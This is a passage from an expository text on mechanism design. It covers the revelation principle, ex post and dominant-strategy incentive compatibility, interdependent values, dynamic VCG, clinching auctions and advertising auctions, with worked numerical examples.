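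If the original mechanism is randomized, the proof still works with expected payoffs, and honesty in the direct mechanism is best on average over the randomization. Suppose a seller asks a bidder to report a value $r$ between 0 and 1, charges her $r^2/2$ whether or not she gets the item, and gives her the item with probability $r$. A bidder with value $v$ has an expected payoff of $vr - r^2/2$, which is highest at $r = v$. The seller can implement this by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and handing over the item if the draw is no higher than $r$. A bidder with value 0.8 who reports honestly pays 0.32. If she had known that the draw would be 0.3, she would have reported 0.3, paid 0.045 and still received the item. Nisan distinguishes this property from a stricter one, in which honesty is best for every outcome of the randomization.

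### Deleting the plans that no type uses

Nisan derives the strong form without a clerk, from his theorem that the equilibrium strategies become dominant once the designer deletes every action that no type uses.

To see why, suppose the other participants choose any remaining actions $x_{-i}$. Each $x_j$ remains only because some type $r_j$ uses it, so $x_j = s_j(r_j)$. By the ex post condition, $s_i(t_i)$ is a best reply to $s_{-i}(r_{-i})$. Deleting actions only removed options, so it cannot have given participant $i$ a better reply. To get a direct mechanism, the designer relabels each remaining action with the type that uses it.

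In the serial auction, an action for bidder 2 is a plan that gives a reply to each possible opening bid. Let values and bids be 4, 7 or 10, and let bidder 1 win ties. If the painting is worth 10 to bidder 1, her payoffs against four of bidder 2's 27 plans are as follows.

| Bidder 2's plan | She opens with 4 | She opens with 7 | She opens with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bid 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Always bid 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
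| Always bid 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bid 7 after a 10, otherwise 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

No opening bid does better for her than 10 against the three plans that honest types use. The plan in the last row is one of the 24 that the deletion removes, and 10 is her worst opening bid against it.

Such a plan is harder to remove from a live auction than from a table, because the seller cannot rule it out by forbidding particular bids. If bidder 2 answers 10 with 7, he bids as an honest bidder with a value of 7 would, and if he answers 7 with 4, he bids as an honest bidder with a value of 4 would. Only the combination is dishonest, and the seller sees only one of his answers in any one auction. To rule out the combination, she has to make him commit to a bid before he can respond to bidder 1's.

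### From a truthful rule back to a procedure

Designers often start instead with a rule for outcomes and payments under which honest reporting is dominant, and want to carry it out by questioning people in turn. One reason is to learn less about them. Gao and Tang (2026), in *Private From Whom?*, compare auction procedures by how much they reveal to the auctioneer and to other bidders. In a rising auction, for example, the auctioneer never learns how high the winner would have gone, whereas in a sealed-bid second-price auction he learns everyone's value.

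In Gao and Tang's terms, a protocol is a set of rules for play together with a recommended strategy for each participant. They prove a converse to the strong form, and credit the underlying point to Nagel and Saitto's 2024 work on "as-if dominant strategy" mechanisms. If honest reporting is dominant under some rule for outcomes and payments, then any pruned protocol that produces the rule's results when everyone follows the recommendations is an ex post equilibrium. Pruning removes every point in the game that no combination of types would reach under the recommended strategies.

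Without pruning, the claim is false. Suppose the seller runs the serial auction for bidders whose values are 4, 7 or 10, but her rules also let bidder 1 open with 5, in which case bidder 1 gets the painting free. No honest bidder ever says 5, so honest bidding still gives the second-price result for every combination of values. But whatever bidder 2's value, bidder 1 does at least as well by saying 5 as by bidding honestly, and usually better. Honesty is therefore not even an ex post equilibrium. The second-price rule is sound, and the problem comes from the added option. Pruning removes that option without changing anything for bidders who follow the recommendations. Gao and Tang also show that pruning does not change what the auctioneer or the bidders learn.

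To prove the converse, suppose participant $i$ departs from her recommended strategy while the others, with types $t_{-i}$, follow theirs, and play ends at $z$. Because the protocol is pruned, some combination of types reaches $z$ by following the recommendations. Let $r_i$ be $i$'s type in that combination. On the way to $z$, $i$ made the moves recommended to type $r_i$, and the others made the moves recommended to types $t_{-i}$. A participant of type $r_i$ who followed the recommendations would therefore also have reached $z$ against the same rivals. So $i$ got what the direct mechanism would have given her for reporting $r_i$, and since honest reporting is dominant in that mechanism, she gained nothing by departing.

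With private values, this and the strong form together imply that a rule and its payments result from an ex post equilibrium of some mechanism if and only if honest reporting is a dominant strategy in the corresponding direct mechanism.

The converse does not give dominant strategies. In the serial auction with bids of 4, 7 and 10, honest bidders can reach all nine combinations of opening bid and reply, so there is nothing to prune. Bidder 2 can still plan to bid 7 after a 10 and 4 otherwise. Pruning leaves this plan in place because it removes only moves, whereas Nisan's deletion removes whole plans, including those made up entirely of ordinary moves.

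The converse does not extend to Bayesian equilibrium either. Gao and Tang point out that a protocol can give a bidder useful information before he acts. Suppose two bidders each believe the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. In a sealed pay-your-bid auction, bidding half their values is an equilibrium. If they bid aloud instead, bidder 1, with a value of 10, opens at 5. Bidder 2, with a value of 7, would have bid 3.50, but now bids just over 5 and makes almost 2. Gao and Tang suggest this as an argument for dominant-strategy rules, whose incentives do not depend on the details of how the auction is run.

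### When values depend on what others know

The proof of the strong form fails if one participant's information affects what the outcome is worth to another. Suppose two bidders each have a private signal about a painting, $s_1$ and $s_2$ (here these letters stand for signals, not strategies), and their values are

$$v_1 = s_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}s_2 \qquad\qquad v_2 = s_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s_1$$

The bidder with the higher signal has the higher value. The seller asks both bidders for their signals, gives the painting to whoever reports the higher one, and charges the winner 1.5 times the other report. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, study auctions with this kind of payment, which they call the winner's pivotal valuation. This is the painting's value to the winner if her signal were only just high enough to win. Here that signal would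 equal the other bidder's, and the painting would be worth 1.5 times that signal to her.

If bidder 2 reports honestly, bidder 1 gets $s_1 + \frac{1}{2}s_2 - 1.5s_2 = s_1 - s_2$ from winning. She wants to win exactly when her signal is higher, and an honest report achieves that whatever $s_2$ is. The same holds for bidder 2, so honest reporting is an ex post equilibrium.

Suppose bidder 1's signal is 5 and bidder 2 reports 4. Bidder 1 reports honestly, wins and pays 6. If bidder 2's signal is 4, the painting is worth 7 to her and she gains 1. If his signal is 0, the painting is worth 5 and she loses 1, so she would have done better to report 3 and lose the auction. The seller receives the same two reports in both cases, and a clerk would play identically, but bidder 1's payoff differs because it depends on bidder 2's signal as well as his report. Honesty can also be a mistake when bidder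 2 understates his signal. If bidder 1's signal is 3 and bidder 2 reports 4 when his signal is 8, she misses a painting worth 7 that she could have bought for 6.

No other payment would fix this. Suppose signals range from 0 to 10, bidder 2 reports 4, and the seller still wants the higher signal to win. Let $P$ be how much more bidder 1 pays if she wins than if she loses. $P$ cannot depend on her own report, or she would choose the report with the lowest price. For honesty to be dominant, a bidder 1 with a signal just above 4 must be willing to win even if bidder 2's true signal is 0. The painting would then be worth barely more than 4 to her, so $P$ can be at most 4. A bidder 1 with a signal just below 4 must be willing to lose even if bidder 2's true signal is 10. The painting would then be worth almost 9 to her, so $P$ must be at least 9. Indirect mechanisms cannot help, because a direct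 mechanism can reproduce the outcomes of any mechanism with dominant strategies. Chung and Ely note that, in general, no efficient mechanism gives bidders dominant strategies when values are interdependent.

The ordinary revelation principle still holds here, since copying an ex post equilibrium yields a direct mechanism in which honesty is an ex post equilibrium. But with an efficient rule, honesty may not be even an ex post equilibrium. Chung and Ely assume a single-crossing condition, which in this example means that a bidder's own signal affects her value more than it affects her rival's. Suppose instead that $v_1 = s_1 + 2s_2$ and $v_2 = s_2 + 2s_1$. The painting should then go to the bidder with the *lower* signal. If bidder 2's signal is 4, bidder 1 should win with a signal of 3, when her value is 11, and lose with a signal of 5, when her value is 13. No price achieves this, because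 it would have to be at most 11 for her to accept in the first case and at least 13 for her to decline in the second.

Even when honesty is an ex post equilibrium, there are other ex post equilibria. Chung and Ely found that a second-price auction with interdependent values has uncountably many inefficient ones. In the original example, the efficient equilibrium has both bidders bidding 1.5 times their signal. Suppose that each bidder changes their bid only when their own signal is between 4 and 6, with bidder 1 bidding $6 + \frac{1}{2}s_1$ and bidder 2 bidding $4 + \frac{1}{2}s_2$. With signals of 4.5 and 5.5, the bids are 8.25 and 6.75. Bidder 1 wins and pays 6.75 for a painting worth 7.25 to her. It is worth 7.75 to bidder 2, but he would have had to pay 8.25 to win it. Neither regrets their bid, even though the painting has gone to the bidder who values it less.

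Private-value second-price auctions also have inefficient equilibria, but these always involve dominated strategies, meaning strategies to which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. In Chung and Ely's construction, neither bidder uses a dominated strategy if the range of altered bids is narrow enough. They show that with two bidders and the single-crossing condition, the efficient equilibrium is nevertheless the only one left after bidders repeatedly rule out dominated strategies, each time taking account of what their rival has already ruled out. The revelation principle fails for this way of predicting play, so a designer who predicts play this way cannot assume that a direct mechanism will do everything an indirect one can.

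### When information arrives over time

The strong form can hold even when a mechanism lasts many rounds. Suppose three people each need a workshop for one period to finish jobs worth 10, 7 and 4, and each period of delay multiplies a job's value by 0.9. The most valuable job should go first. The other two jobs would together be worth $7 + 0.9 \times 4 = 10.6$ without the wait and are worth 9.54 with it, so the first person should pay 1.06 for the delay. Everyone knows the value of their job at the start, so they can report it then. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) begin *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* with a scheduling problem of this type and remark that a static mechanism could have solved it.

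Some participants learn as they go, such as firms that compete every period for a licence and find out what it is worth only by holding it. They can't report at the start what they will learn later, so the designer has to ask for new reports each period. In Bergemann and Välimäki's model, everyone can see past reports, values remain private, and each participant's information is independent of the others'.

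Their mechanism is a dynamic version of VCG. Let $W$ be the highest expected discounted total value that all participants can get from now on, and let $W_{-i}$ be the same total without participant $i$. In each period, the designer takes the decision that maximizes the total, given the reports, and charges $i$ the loss that the decision causes the others, both in that period and in their expected future value. If everyone is honest from now on, participant $i$ can expect to receive her marginal contribution, $W - W_{-i}$.

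To check that honesty is best, suppose that everyone will be honest from the next period on, so that $i$ will then receive her marginal contribution. Her current value plus this contribution, minus her payment, equals the total value, now and later, that results from today's decision, minus $W_{-i}$. Her report cannot change $W_{-i}$. It can change today's decision, but if she reports honestly, the designer picks the decision with the highest total, so a lie cannot raise what $i$ gets. Checking one period at a time is enough, because if no single lie ever benefits her, no series of lies does either.

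Bergemann and Välimäki call this property *periodic* ex post incentive compatibility. Reporting truthfully in each period is best whatever the others' current information and whatever has happened so far, but it may not look best later. For example, a firm that expects a licence to be worth 6 and pays 5 for it may find out that it is worth 1 and wish it had reported less. Knowing its rivals' information at the time would not have changed its report.

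Honesty is also not dominant, even though values are private, because the argument assumes that the others will be honest in later periods. Suppose two firms compete for a one-year licence in each of two years, and holding it has no effect on its later value. The winner each year then pays the other firm's reported value. The licence is worth 10 to firm 1 in both years. It is worth 7 to firm 2 in the first year and 9 in the second, but firm 2 learns the second value only later. If both are honest, firm 1 wins both years and makes a profit of 3 in the first and 1 in the second.

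Now suppose that firm 2 takes turns. It reports its true value in the first year. In the second year, it reports 0 if it held the licence in the first, and its true value otherwise. If firm 1 is honest, it still makes 4 in all. If firm 1 reports 5 in the first year, it loses that licence but gets the next one for nothing, and makes 10 in all. Firm 2 also does better, since it pays 5 for a licence worth 7 instead of getting nothing.

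A clerk cannot prevent this by collecting all the reports in advance, because firm 2 does not yet know its second-year value. Keeping them secret does not prevent it either, because firm 2 only needs to know whether it won.

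## When an indirect auction gives exactly the truthful outcome and prices

For any ex post equilibrium with private values, there is a truthful direct mechanism with the same outcomes and payments. But the seller may still not know what those payments will be. She may know that her multi-round auction gives the goods to the people who value them most, but not whether it will raise more than a sealed auction. Usually it won't, because the allocation almost completely determines the payments.

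### What has to match

Two mechanisms are outcome-equivalent if, in equilibrium, they give the same allocation and the same payments at every profile of types. For example, a rising clock auction for one painting is outcome-equivalent to a sealed second-price auction. Vickrey's pay-your-bid auction also always picks the same winner, but its payments match those of the second-price auction only on average. With three bidders, a winner whose value is 10 pays about 6.67 whether the next-highest value is 7 or 9.

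An indirect mechanism is outcome-equivalent to a given truthful direct mechanism if the following hold for every participant:

- Her value for an outcome depends only on her own type.
- The strategies in the indirect mechanism form an ex post equilibrium.
- Both mechanisms choose the same allocation at every profile of types.
- Whatever the others' types, at least one of her possible types gets nothing, and that type pays the same in both mechanisms.
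- Her possible types form a connected set, which roughly means a set without gaps.

Bidders do not have to bid their values in the indirect mechanism. We can replace it with the truthful direct mechanism that reproduces its outcomes, and then compare two truthful direct mechanisms that allocate in the same way.

### Why the allocation fixes the payments

Suppose two payment rules, $p$ and $p'$, both make honesty dominant for the same allocation rule, and each participant's possible types form a connected set. Then for every participant $i$ there is a function $h_i$ such that

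$$p'_i(t_i, t_{-i}) = p_i(t_i, t_{-i}) + h_i(t_{-i})$$

The rules can differ only by an amount that $i$'s own report does not affect. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that VCG payments are unique in this sense when participants may value the outcomes in any way. Bengt Holmström extended the result in 1979 to smaller sets of types, as long as a smooth path within the set joins any two types. Nisan gives a short proof for connected sets.

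Suppose one painting is for sale, the highest rival bid is 7, and bidder 1 wins if her value is above 7. With a value of 7.01 she wins, so winning can cost her at most 7.01 more than losing, or she would pretend to have a lower value. With a value of 6.99 she loses, so winning must cost at least 6.99 more, or she would pretend to have a higher one. The same argument with values closer to 7 shows that the difference must be exactly 7. Any payment rule that makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy must satisfy the same bounds.

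For the general case, fix the others' reports. By the taxation principle, participant $i$ then faces one price for each outcome, $p_a$ for outcome $a$ under one rule and $p'_a$ under the other. Call outcomes $a$ and $b$ neighbours if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a type $v$ that gets $a$ and a type $w$ that gets $b$, and the two types' values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every outcome. Type $v$ must not want to pass for $w$, nor $w$ for $v$, so

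$$v(b) - v(a) \;\le\; p_b - p_a \;\le\; w(b) - w(a)$$

The two bounds are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, and $p'_b - p'_a$ also lies between them. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the two price differences are equal.

A chain of neighbours connects $a$ to every other outcome that $i$ could bring about. If some outcomes could not be reached this way, there would be a gap between the types that get the reachable outcomes and the types that get the others, and the set of types would not be connected. The difference between $p$ and $p'$ stays the same along each chain, so it is the same for all these outcomes. It can change with the others' reports, so it is written $h_i(t_{-i})$.

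The result fails without connectedness. Suppose values are whole numbers, bidder 1 wins ties, and the highest rival bid is 7. She wins with a value of 7 and loses with a value of 6, so her price can be anywhere from 6 to 7. The seller can charge her 6.50 instead of 7, and honesty remains dominant. Nisan's version of this counterexample allows any shift of less than a half, but here the price can only shift down because bidder 1 wins ties. At a price of 7.50, she would regret winning with a value of 7. If the only possible values are 4, 7 and 10, the seller can choose any price from 4 to 7.

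The condition about participants who get nothing matters too. Suppose a painting is worth between 10 and 20 to bidder 1 and at most 5 to anyone else. An efficient auction always gives it to her, so no type of hers loses, and the seller could charge her a flat 8 instead of the highest rival bid without giving her a reason to lie.

VCG makes honesty a dominant strategy and always picks an efficient allocation, meaning one with the highest total value. Any other auction must charge exactly the VCG prices if it has an efficient ex post equilibrium in which bidders who win nothing pay nothing. Leaving aside ties, its truthful copy has the same allocation rule as VCG, so participant $i$'s payments in the two mechanisms can differ only by a term $h_i(t_{-i})$ that does not depend on her own type. If she had no use for any of the goods, she would win nothing and pay nothing in either mechanism, so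 $h_i(t_{-i})$ must be zero for that type and therefore for all her types. Iwasaki, Fujita and colleagues (2013), in *VCG-equivalent in Expectation Mechanism*, state the same requirement for auctions that question bidders in several rounds, and give up ex post equilibrium to match VCG on average instead.

The same limit applies to the town with the bridge. VCG raises only 60 of the 100 that the bridge costs. Nisan concludes that no procedure, even one with several rounds of pledges, covers the cost if it has an ex post equilibrium that builds the bridge exactly when it is worth its cost and never leaves a resident worse off. In such an equilibrium, a resident who has no use for the bridge can't pay anything, so nobody else can pay more than under VCG.

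### A rising-price auction that overshoots

The result can also be used to test a new auction. If honest bidding leads to an efficient allocation but not to the VCG prices, then honest bidding is not an ex post equilibrium.

In the earlier two-good example, bidder 1 values a at 10, b at 4 and the pair at 12, and bidder 2 values them at 10, 5 and 14. Under VCG, bidder 1 gets a for 9 and bidder 2 gets b for 2. Lavi and Oren's *Side-Communication Yields Efficiency of Ascending Auctions* uses the same values to study a rising-price auction. Each good has the same price for both bidders. The bidders keep saying which goods they would buy at the current prices, and the price of a good rises while both want it. If they answer honestly, the auction runs as follows.

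| Price of a | Price of b | Bidder 1 asks for | Bidder 2 asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | both | both |
| 2 to 8 | 2 | a | both |
| 8 to 9 | 2 to 3 | a and b by turns | both |
| 9 | 3 | a | b |

Once bidder 1 has a, good b adds only 2 to her total value, so she drops b when its price reaches 2. When the price of a reaches 8, she would gain 2 from buying either good alone. Any further rise in the price of a makes her switch to b, and a small rise in the price of b makes her switch back, so both prices rise together. When the price of a reaches 9, bidder 2 no longer gains from adding a to b, and the auction ends with prices of 9 for a and 3 for b.

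The allocation is efficient, but bidder 2 pays 3 instead of 2. The price of b rises too high because bidder 1, who ends up winning a, keeps bidding for b as a substitute. By the test, honest bidding is therefore not an ex post equilibrium of this auction. The test guarantees only that some bidder has a profitable lie at some profile of values, not necessarily this one, but here bidder 2 has one. If he stops asking for a when the prices are 8 and 2, the auction ends at once and he gets b for 2, which raises his profit from 2 to 3. Bidder 1 also gains, since she gets a for 8.

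Bidder 2 can't simply adopt this as his new plan. Suppose bidder 1 had valued a at 8.2, b at 2.2 and the pair at 10.2. The bidding would have looked the same up to prices of 8 and 2. But if bidder 2 had stayed honest from there, bidder 1 would have quit at 8.2 and 2.2, and bidder 2 would have won both goods for 10.4, a profit of 3.6. Dropping a would have earned him only 3.

Lavi and Oren prove that, unless the bidders can send each other messages, no strategies give this auction an efficient ex post equilibrium. They first show that in such an equilibrium a bidder who most wants both goods at the current prices must ask for both. If she asked only for a, a rival who has a low value for b and should win nothing could ask for b alone and get it at a low price.

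Now let bidder 1 value a, b and the pair at 4 each, and let bidder 2 value them at 10, 11 and 12. Bidder 1 should get a for 1, and bidder 2 should get b for nothing. Bidder 2 must ask for both goods at the start, so bidder 1 must not ask for b, because that would raise b's price above zero. She can't ask for nothing either, because bidder 2 would then get both goods. So she must open by asking for a alone. But if bidder 2's values for a and b were swapped, he should get a for nothing, and bidder 1's opening request would raise its price. She can't know which values bidder 2 has when she opens.

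In Lavi and Oren's equilibrium, a short exchange between the bidders restores the truthful outcome. A bidder who is about to start switching between the goods tells her rival, who replies with the good she should stick to. In the first example, bidder 2 tells bidder 1 to stick to a. Bidder 1 does so even after the price of a passes 8 and b looks like the better buy, and the auction ends at the VCG prices of 9 and 2. At those prices she makes 1 from a and would make 2 from b, but she couldn't have bought b for 2, because bidder 2 would have competed for it up to 4, its full value to bidder 1. Bidder 1's bidding is not strictly honest, and an outsider could take the exchange for collusion. Yet the result is efficient, and neither bidder would regret following the advice after learning the other's values.

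The seller can also keep the bidders from talking and change the prices instead. In *An Ascending-Price Generalized Vickrey Auction* (Parkes and Ungar, 2002), the seller sets prices on bundles of goods, which can differ between bidders, and the auction reaches the VCG payments in an ex post equilibrium. In *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001), bidders name prices for packages, and straightforward bidding is an ex post equilibrium when the goods are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good never makes a bidder give up another.

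When the goods are not substitutes, their auction can fail the test. In the two-licence sale where VCG collects nothing, one bidder will pay $2 billion for the pair and two others will each pay $2 billion for a single licence. Straightforward bidding in the package auction leads to the lowest revenue at which no group of bidders could offer the seller a better deal, which here is $2 billion because the bidder who wants the pair would pay that much. Each single-licence bidder would gain by stopping early and leaving the other to outbid the bidder who wants the pair, so straightforward bidding is not an ex post equilibrium if bidders might have such values.

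### The clinching auction

With identical goods, a single price can reward dishonest bidding even more readily. Suppose two units are for sale. A values a first unit at 10 and a second at 6, and B values them at 8 and 3. The price rises until the bidders together want no more than two units, and everybody pays the final price. If both bid honestly, B cuts his demand to one unit at 3, A cuts hers to one at 6, and each pays 6, which leaves A a profit of 4. If A instead asks for only one unit from the start, the auction ends at 3 and her profit is 7.

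*An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (Ausubel, 2004) describes a 1999 German auction in which ten nearly identical licences were offered to four mobile phone companies. Mannesmann opened at 40 million marks per megahertz on five licences and 36.36 million on the other five. Each new bid had to be at least 10 percent higher, so a rival could take the cheaper five for about 40 million. T-Mobil bid 40.01 million on those and nobody bid again, so the two largest companies won five licences each after two rounds.

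Ausubel's remedy is to stop charging everyone the final price. The price still rises, and bidders still say how many units they want. Whenever a bidder's rivals together want fewer units than are for sale, she "clinches" the difference and pays the current price for each newly clinched unit. If A and B bid honestly, which Ausubel calls sincere bidding, the auction runs as follows.

| Price | A asks for | B asks for | Result |
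|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 2 | 2 | Nobody clinches |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | A clinches one unit at 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | B clinches one unit at 6, and the auction ends |

These are the VCG prices. Without A, B would win both units, worth 11 to him. With A, he wins one, worth 8, so A owes 3. Without B, A would win both units, worth 16 to her. With B, she wins one, worth 10, so B owes 6. In general, if $m$ units are for sale, a bidder's VCG price for her $j$th unit is the price at which her rivals' total demand falls to $m - j$, as Brown University's *The Clinching Auction* points out. She clinches the unit at this same price.

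Sincere bidding is an ex post equilibrium because a sincere rival responds only to the price. If B is sincere, A can buy one unit for 3 and a second for 8, and her bids can't change those prices. Sincere bidding gets her the first unit without making her pay 8 for the second, which is worth 6 to her. The argument depends on each extra unit being worth no more than the one before, which Ausubel assumes. Otherwise a bidder might have to clinch a unit for more than it is worth to her before she could clinch a profitable one.

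If the bidders can see each other's demands, sincere bidding is not dominant. Suppose the clock pauses whenever somebody cuts demand, so that others can respond at the same price. B plans to ask for two units until the price reaches 9, but if A cuts her demand before the price reaches 5, he will immediately give up any units he has not already clinched.

If A bids sincerely, she cuts her demand to one unit at a price of 6, and B clinches a unit. B keeps bidding for the other until the price reaches 9. A then gets it for 9 and makes a profit of 1. If she instead cuts her demand to one unit at a price of 1, B clinches a unit at that price and stops bidding for the other, which A gets for 1. Her profit is then 9.

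This strategy is risky for B, because if a first unit were worth only 7 to A, B would pay 7 for a second unit worth 3 to him. Ausubel describes a similar strategy and supposes that a rival might follow it "for some bizarre reason". But B benefits if A cuts her demand early, since he then gets his unit for 1 instead of 6.

Ausubel considers three rules about what bidders can see: all bids, only the total demand, or only whether the auction is still open. He states that sincere bidding is an ex post equilibrium under all three, from every point in the auction onwards, including points that sincere bidders would never reach. He finds it a dominant strategy only when bidders learn nothing except that the auction is still open. Bidders then cannot tell whether a rival has cut her demand, so they can't reward her for it.

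The result needed a correction. If several bidders cut their demand at the same price, they may together want fewer units than are left, and the seller must make somebody take a unit they have just stopped asking for. In a comment with the same title as the original article, *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects*, Okamoto (2018) gave a counterexample to the ex post claim and changed the auction so that the claim holds. Ausubel (2018), replying under the same title, accepted that he had misspecified the rule for allocating such units and added that in auctions with several rounds, such details can determine whether honest bidding is optimal.

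The equivalence with the sealed auction also depends on payoffs being value minus payment. In Ausubel's main example, five licences are for sale and one bidder values a first, second and third licence at $123 million, $113 million and $103 million. She clinches them at $65 million, $75 million and $85 million, for a total of $225 million. With a budget of $240 million, she can still afford all three in the clinching auction. But to win all three in the sealed VCG auction, she would have to bid more than $85 million for each, or over $255 million in total. If her bids can't total more than her budget, she loses the third licence to a rival who values it at $85 million. Ausubel also expected bidders to find clinching easier to understand than sealed VCG bidding, and the early laboratory tests he cites mostly support this.

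### Advertising auctions and bids below value

Bidding is truthful in the equilibrium of the clinching auction, but the generalized English auction has an equilibrium with the same payoffs as VCG in which almost nobody bids their value. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) introduced the generalized English auction to analyse how search engines sold advertising. At the time, Google earned over 98 percent of its revenue from a related sealed-bid format, the generalized second-price auction. In that auction, advertisers bid an amount per click, positions on the page are assigned from top to bottom in order of bids, and each advertiser pays the next-highest bid per click. With a single position, this is the second-price auction.

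Suppose the top position gets 200 clicks an hour and the lower one 100, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If they bid honestly, advertiser 1 pays $4 for each of her 200 clicks, or $800, and advertiser 2 pays $200. Under VCG, advertiser 2 would also pay $200, but advertiser 1 would pay $600, because without her advertiser 2 would get 100 more clicks worth $4 each and advertiser 3 would get 100 clicks worth $2 each.

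So honest bidding fails the test, although it happens to be everyone's best reply at these values. Advertiser 1 makes $1,200 in the top position and would make $800 in the lower one. But if a click were worth $5 to her instead of $10, she would gain by lying. An honest bid would earn her $1 on each of 200 clicks, or $200, while a bid of $3 would earn her $3 on each of 100 clicks, or $300. The sealed auction generally has no dominant strategies either, because how far an advertiser should shade her bid depends on the bids below hers.

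In the generalized English auction, the advertisers can see some of those bids. The price per click rises from zero, and each advertiser chooses when to drop out. Her bid is the price at which she leaves. The last one left gets the top position, and the other positions and the payments follow the rules of the sealed auction. No search engine ran such an auction, but Edelman and colleagues use it to model how bids might settle down when advertisers can keep revising them.

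Suppose $k$ advertisers are left and the last one to leave did so at price $b$. Write $\alpha_k$ for the number of clicks in position $k$. Whoever leaves next gets position $k$ and pays $b$ per click. An advertiser with value $s$ should hold out until she would be equally happy with that position at $b$ and with the one above it at the current price $p$:

$$\alpha_k (s - b) = \alpha_{k-1}(s - p) \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = s - \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k-1}}(s - b)$$

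While all three advertisers are in, the next to leave gets no clicks, so each should stay until the price reaches her value. Advertiser 3 leaves at $2. Advertiser 2 could now take the lower position at $2 a click, for a profit of $200. He would make the same profit from the top position at $3 a click, so he leaves at $3, a dollar below his value. If advertiser 3 had left at $1, advertiser 2 would have left at $2.50. Advertiser 1 pays $3 for each of 200 clicks and advertiser 2 pays $2 for each of 100, so their totals of $600 and $200 equal the VCG payments.

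No advertiser would want to act differently after learning the others' values. For example, advertiser 1 would have stayed until the price reached $6, so to get the top position advertiser 2 would have had to pay $1,200 for clicks worth $800 to him. Edelman and colleagues prove that this is an ex post equilibrium, and the only perfect Bayesian equilibrium (one that is optimal at every stage given the advertisers' beliefs) in strategies that vary continuously with value. Because the equilibrium is ex post and efficient, the VCG payments follow from the uniqueness result without any calculation. In the sealed auction, advertiser 2 would have to bid $3 without having seen advertiser 3 leave at $2. Edelman and colleagues therefore analyse the sealed version as if advertisers had already learned each other's values, and find many equilibria, only some of which have the VCG payments.

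The equilibrium strategies in the generalized English auction are not dominant either. Suppose we add a third position with 50 clicks and a fourth advertiser, and one of the advertisers values a click at $10. When the first of her rivals leaves at $2, her equilibrium strategy is to stay until $6 and, if nobody else has left by then, to take the third position for a profit of $400. But suppose one of the two remaining rivals plans to leave at $7, and the other plans to leave immediately after. If she stays in, she gets the top position at $7 a click and makes $600. If both rivals were instead following the equilibrium strategy, each would need a value of at least $12 to stay until $7 with three advertisers left, and the one who remained would then stay until at least $9.50. She would make at most $300, so leaving at $6 would be better.

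## Non-truthful equilibria inside truthful auctions

The generalized English auction yields the VCG payoffs although hardly any bidders bid their values. Conversely, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a sealed second-price auction, but the auction also has ex post equilibria with winners and prices quite different from those under truthful bidding.

Suppose a painting sold in a second-price auction can be worth anything from 0 to 10 to each of three bidders. Bidder 1 bids 10 whatever it is worth to her, and the other two always bid 0, so she wins and pays nothing. She can't do better than that, and a rival who outbid her would pay 10 for a painting worth at most 10 to him. Nobody would change their bid on learning the others' values, so this is an ex post equilibrium.

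In the direct mechanism that copies this equilibrium, the clerk bids 10 for bidder 1 and 0 for the others, whatever they report, so bidder 1 always gets the painting free. Honesty is trivially a dominant strategy because reports have no effect. This mechanism is truthful, but it is not the second-price auction, because it gives bidder 1 the painting even if it is worth 1 to her and 9 to bidder 2.

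### All the equilibria of the second-price auction

*All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (Blume and Heidhues, 2004) characterizes every equilibrium of the second-price auction with three or more bidders whose private values are independent. *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction* (Blume, Heidhues and colleagues, 2006) does the same for several identical units. With only one unit, the later result gives two kinds of equilibria. In the first, just described, one bidder bids at or above the highest possible value and the rest bid zero. The second has a threshold, say 5. Bidders with values above 5 bid their values, and those with values below 5 bid 0, except bidder 1, who bids 5.

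Because honest bidding is dominant, we can check such an equilibrium by comparing each bid with the honest one. If bidder 2's value is 4, bidding 4 instead of 0 would not help him, because bidder 1 always bids at least 5. If bidder 1's value is 3, bidding 3 instead of 5 would change nothing, because nobody else bids between 0 and 5. Honest bidding is the special case in which the threshold is zero.

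| Values of bidders 1, 2, 3 | Honest bidding | Threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | Bidder 1 wins, pays 3 | Bidder 1 wins, pays 0 |
| 1, 4, 3 | Bidder 2 wins, pays 3 | Bidder 1 wins, pays 0 |
| 2, 7, 4 | Bidder 2 wins, pays 4 | Bidder 2 wins, pays 5 |

The seller does better in the last row. But in every equilibrium other than the truthful one, some bidder sometimes wins without paying, which is why Blume and colleagues call these equilibria collusive. With two identical units, for example, bidders 1 and 2 each get a unit free if they each bid 10 for one unit and 0 for a second while everyone else bids 0.

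With only two bidders, there are still more equilibria. In one, both bid honestly unless their value is between 4 and 6, in which case bidder 1 bids 6 and bidder 2 bids 4. Neither ever bids strictly between 4 and 6, so bidder 1 loses nothing by overbidding in that range, nor does bidder 2 by underbidding. A third bidder with a value of 5 would want to bid inside the gap, since she might win at 4. If she bid 5, bidder 1 would risk paying 5 for an item he values at 4.50 by bidding 6.

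Blume and Heidhues show that, with at least three bidders, any effective reserve price removes all the equilibria except the truthful one through a similar chain of reactions. Suppose the seller will not sell for less than 1. If the painting is worth 0.50 to bidder 1, she no longer wants to bid 10, because winning would cost her at least 1. She therefore stays out when her value is below 1, which gives bidders 2 and 3 a reason to bid whenever their values are above 1. Once they do, bidding 10 is risky for bidder 1 even with a value of 3, since she may pay 7. In the only remaining equilibrium, everyone with a value above 1 bids that value.

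Even without a reserve price, the lopsided equilibria seem fragile. Bidding 10 for a painting worth 2 is a dominated strategy, and bidder 1 loses 6 if somebody bids 8 by mistake. Unless the bidders are colluding, it is hard to see why they would play this way. In auctions of many goods, bidders have a more innocent reason not to bid honestly, since doing so takes too much work.

### Bidding only on some bundles

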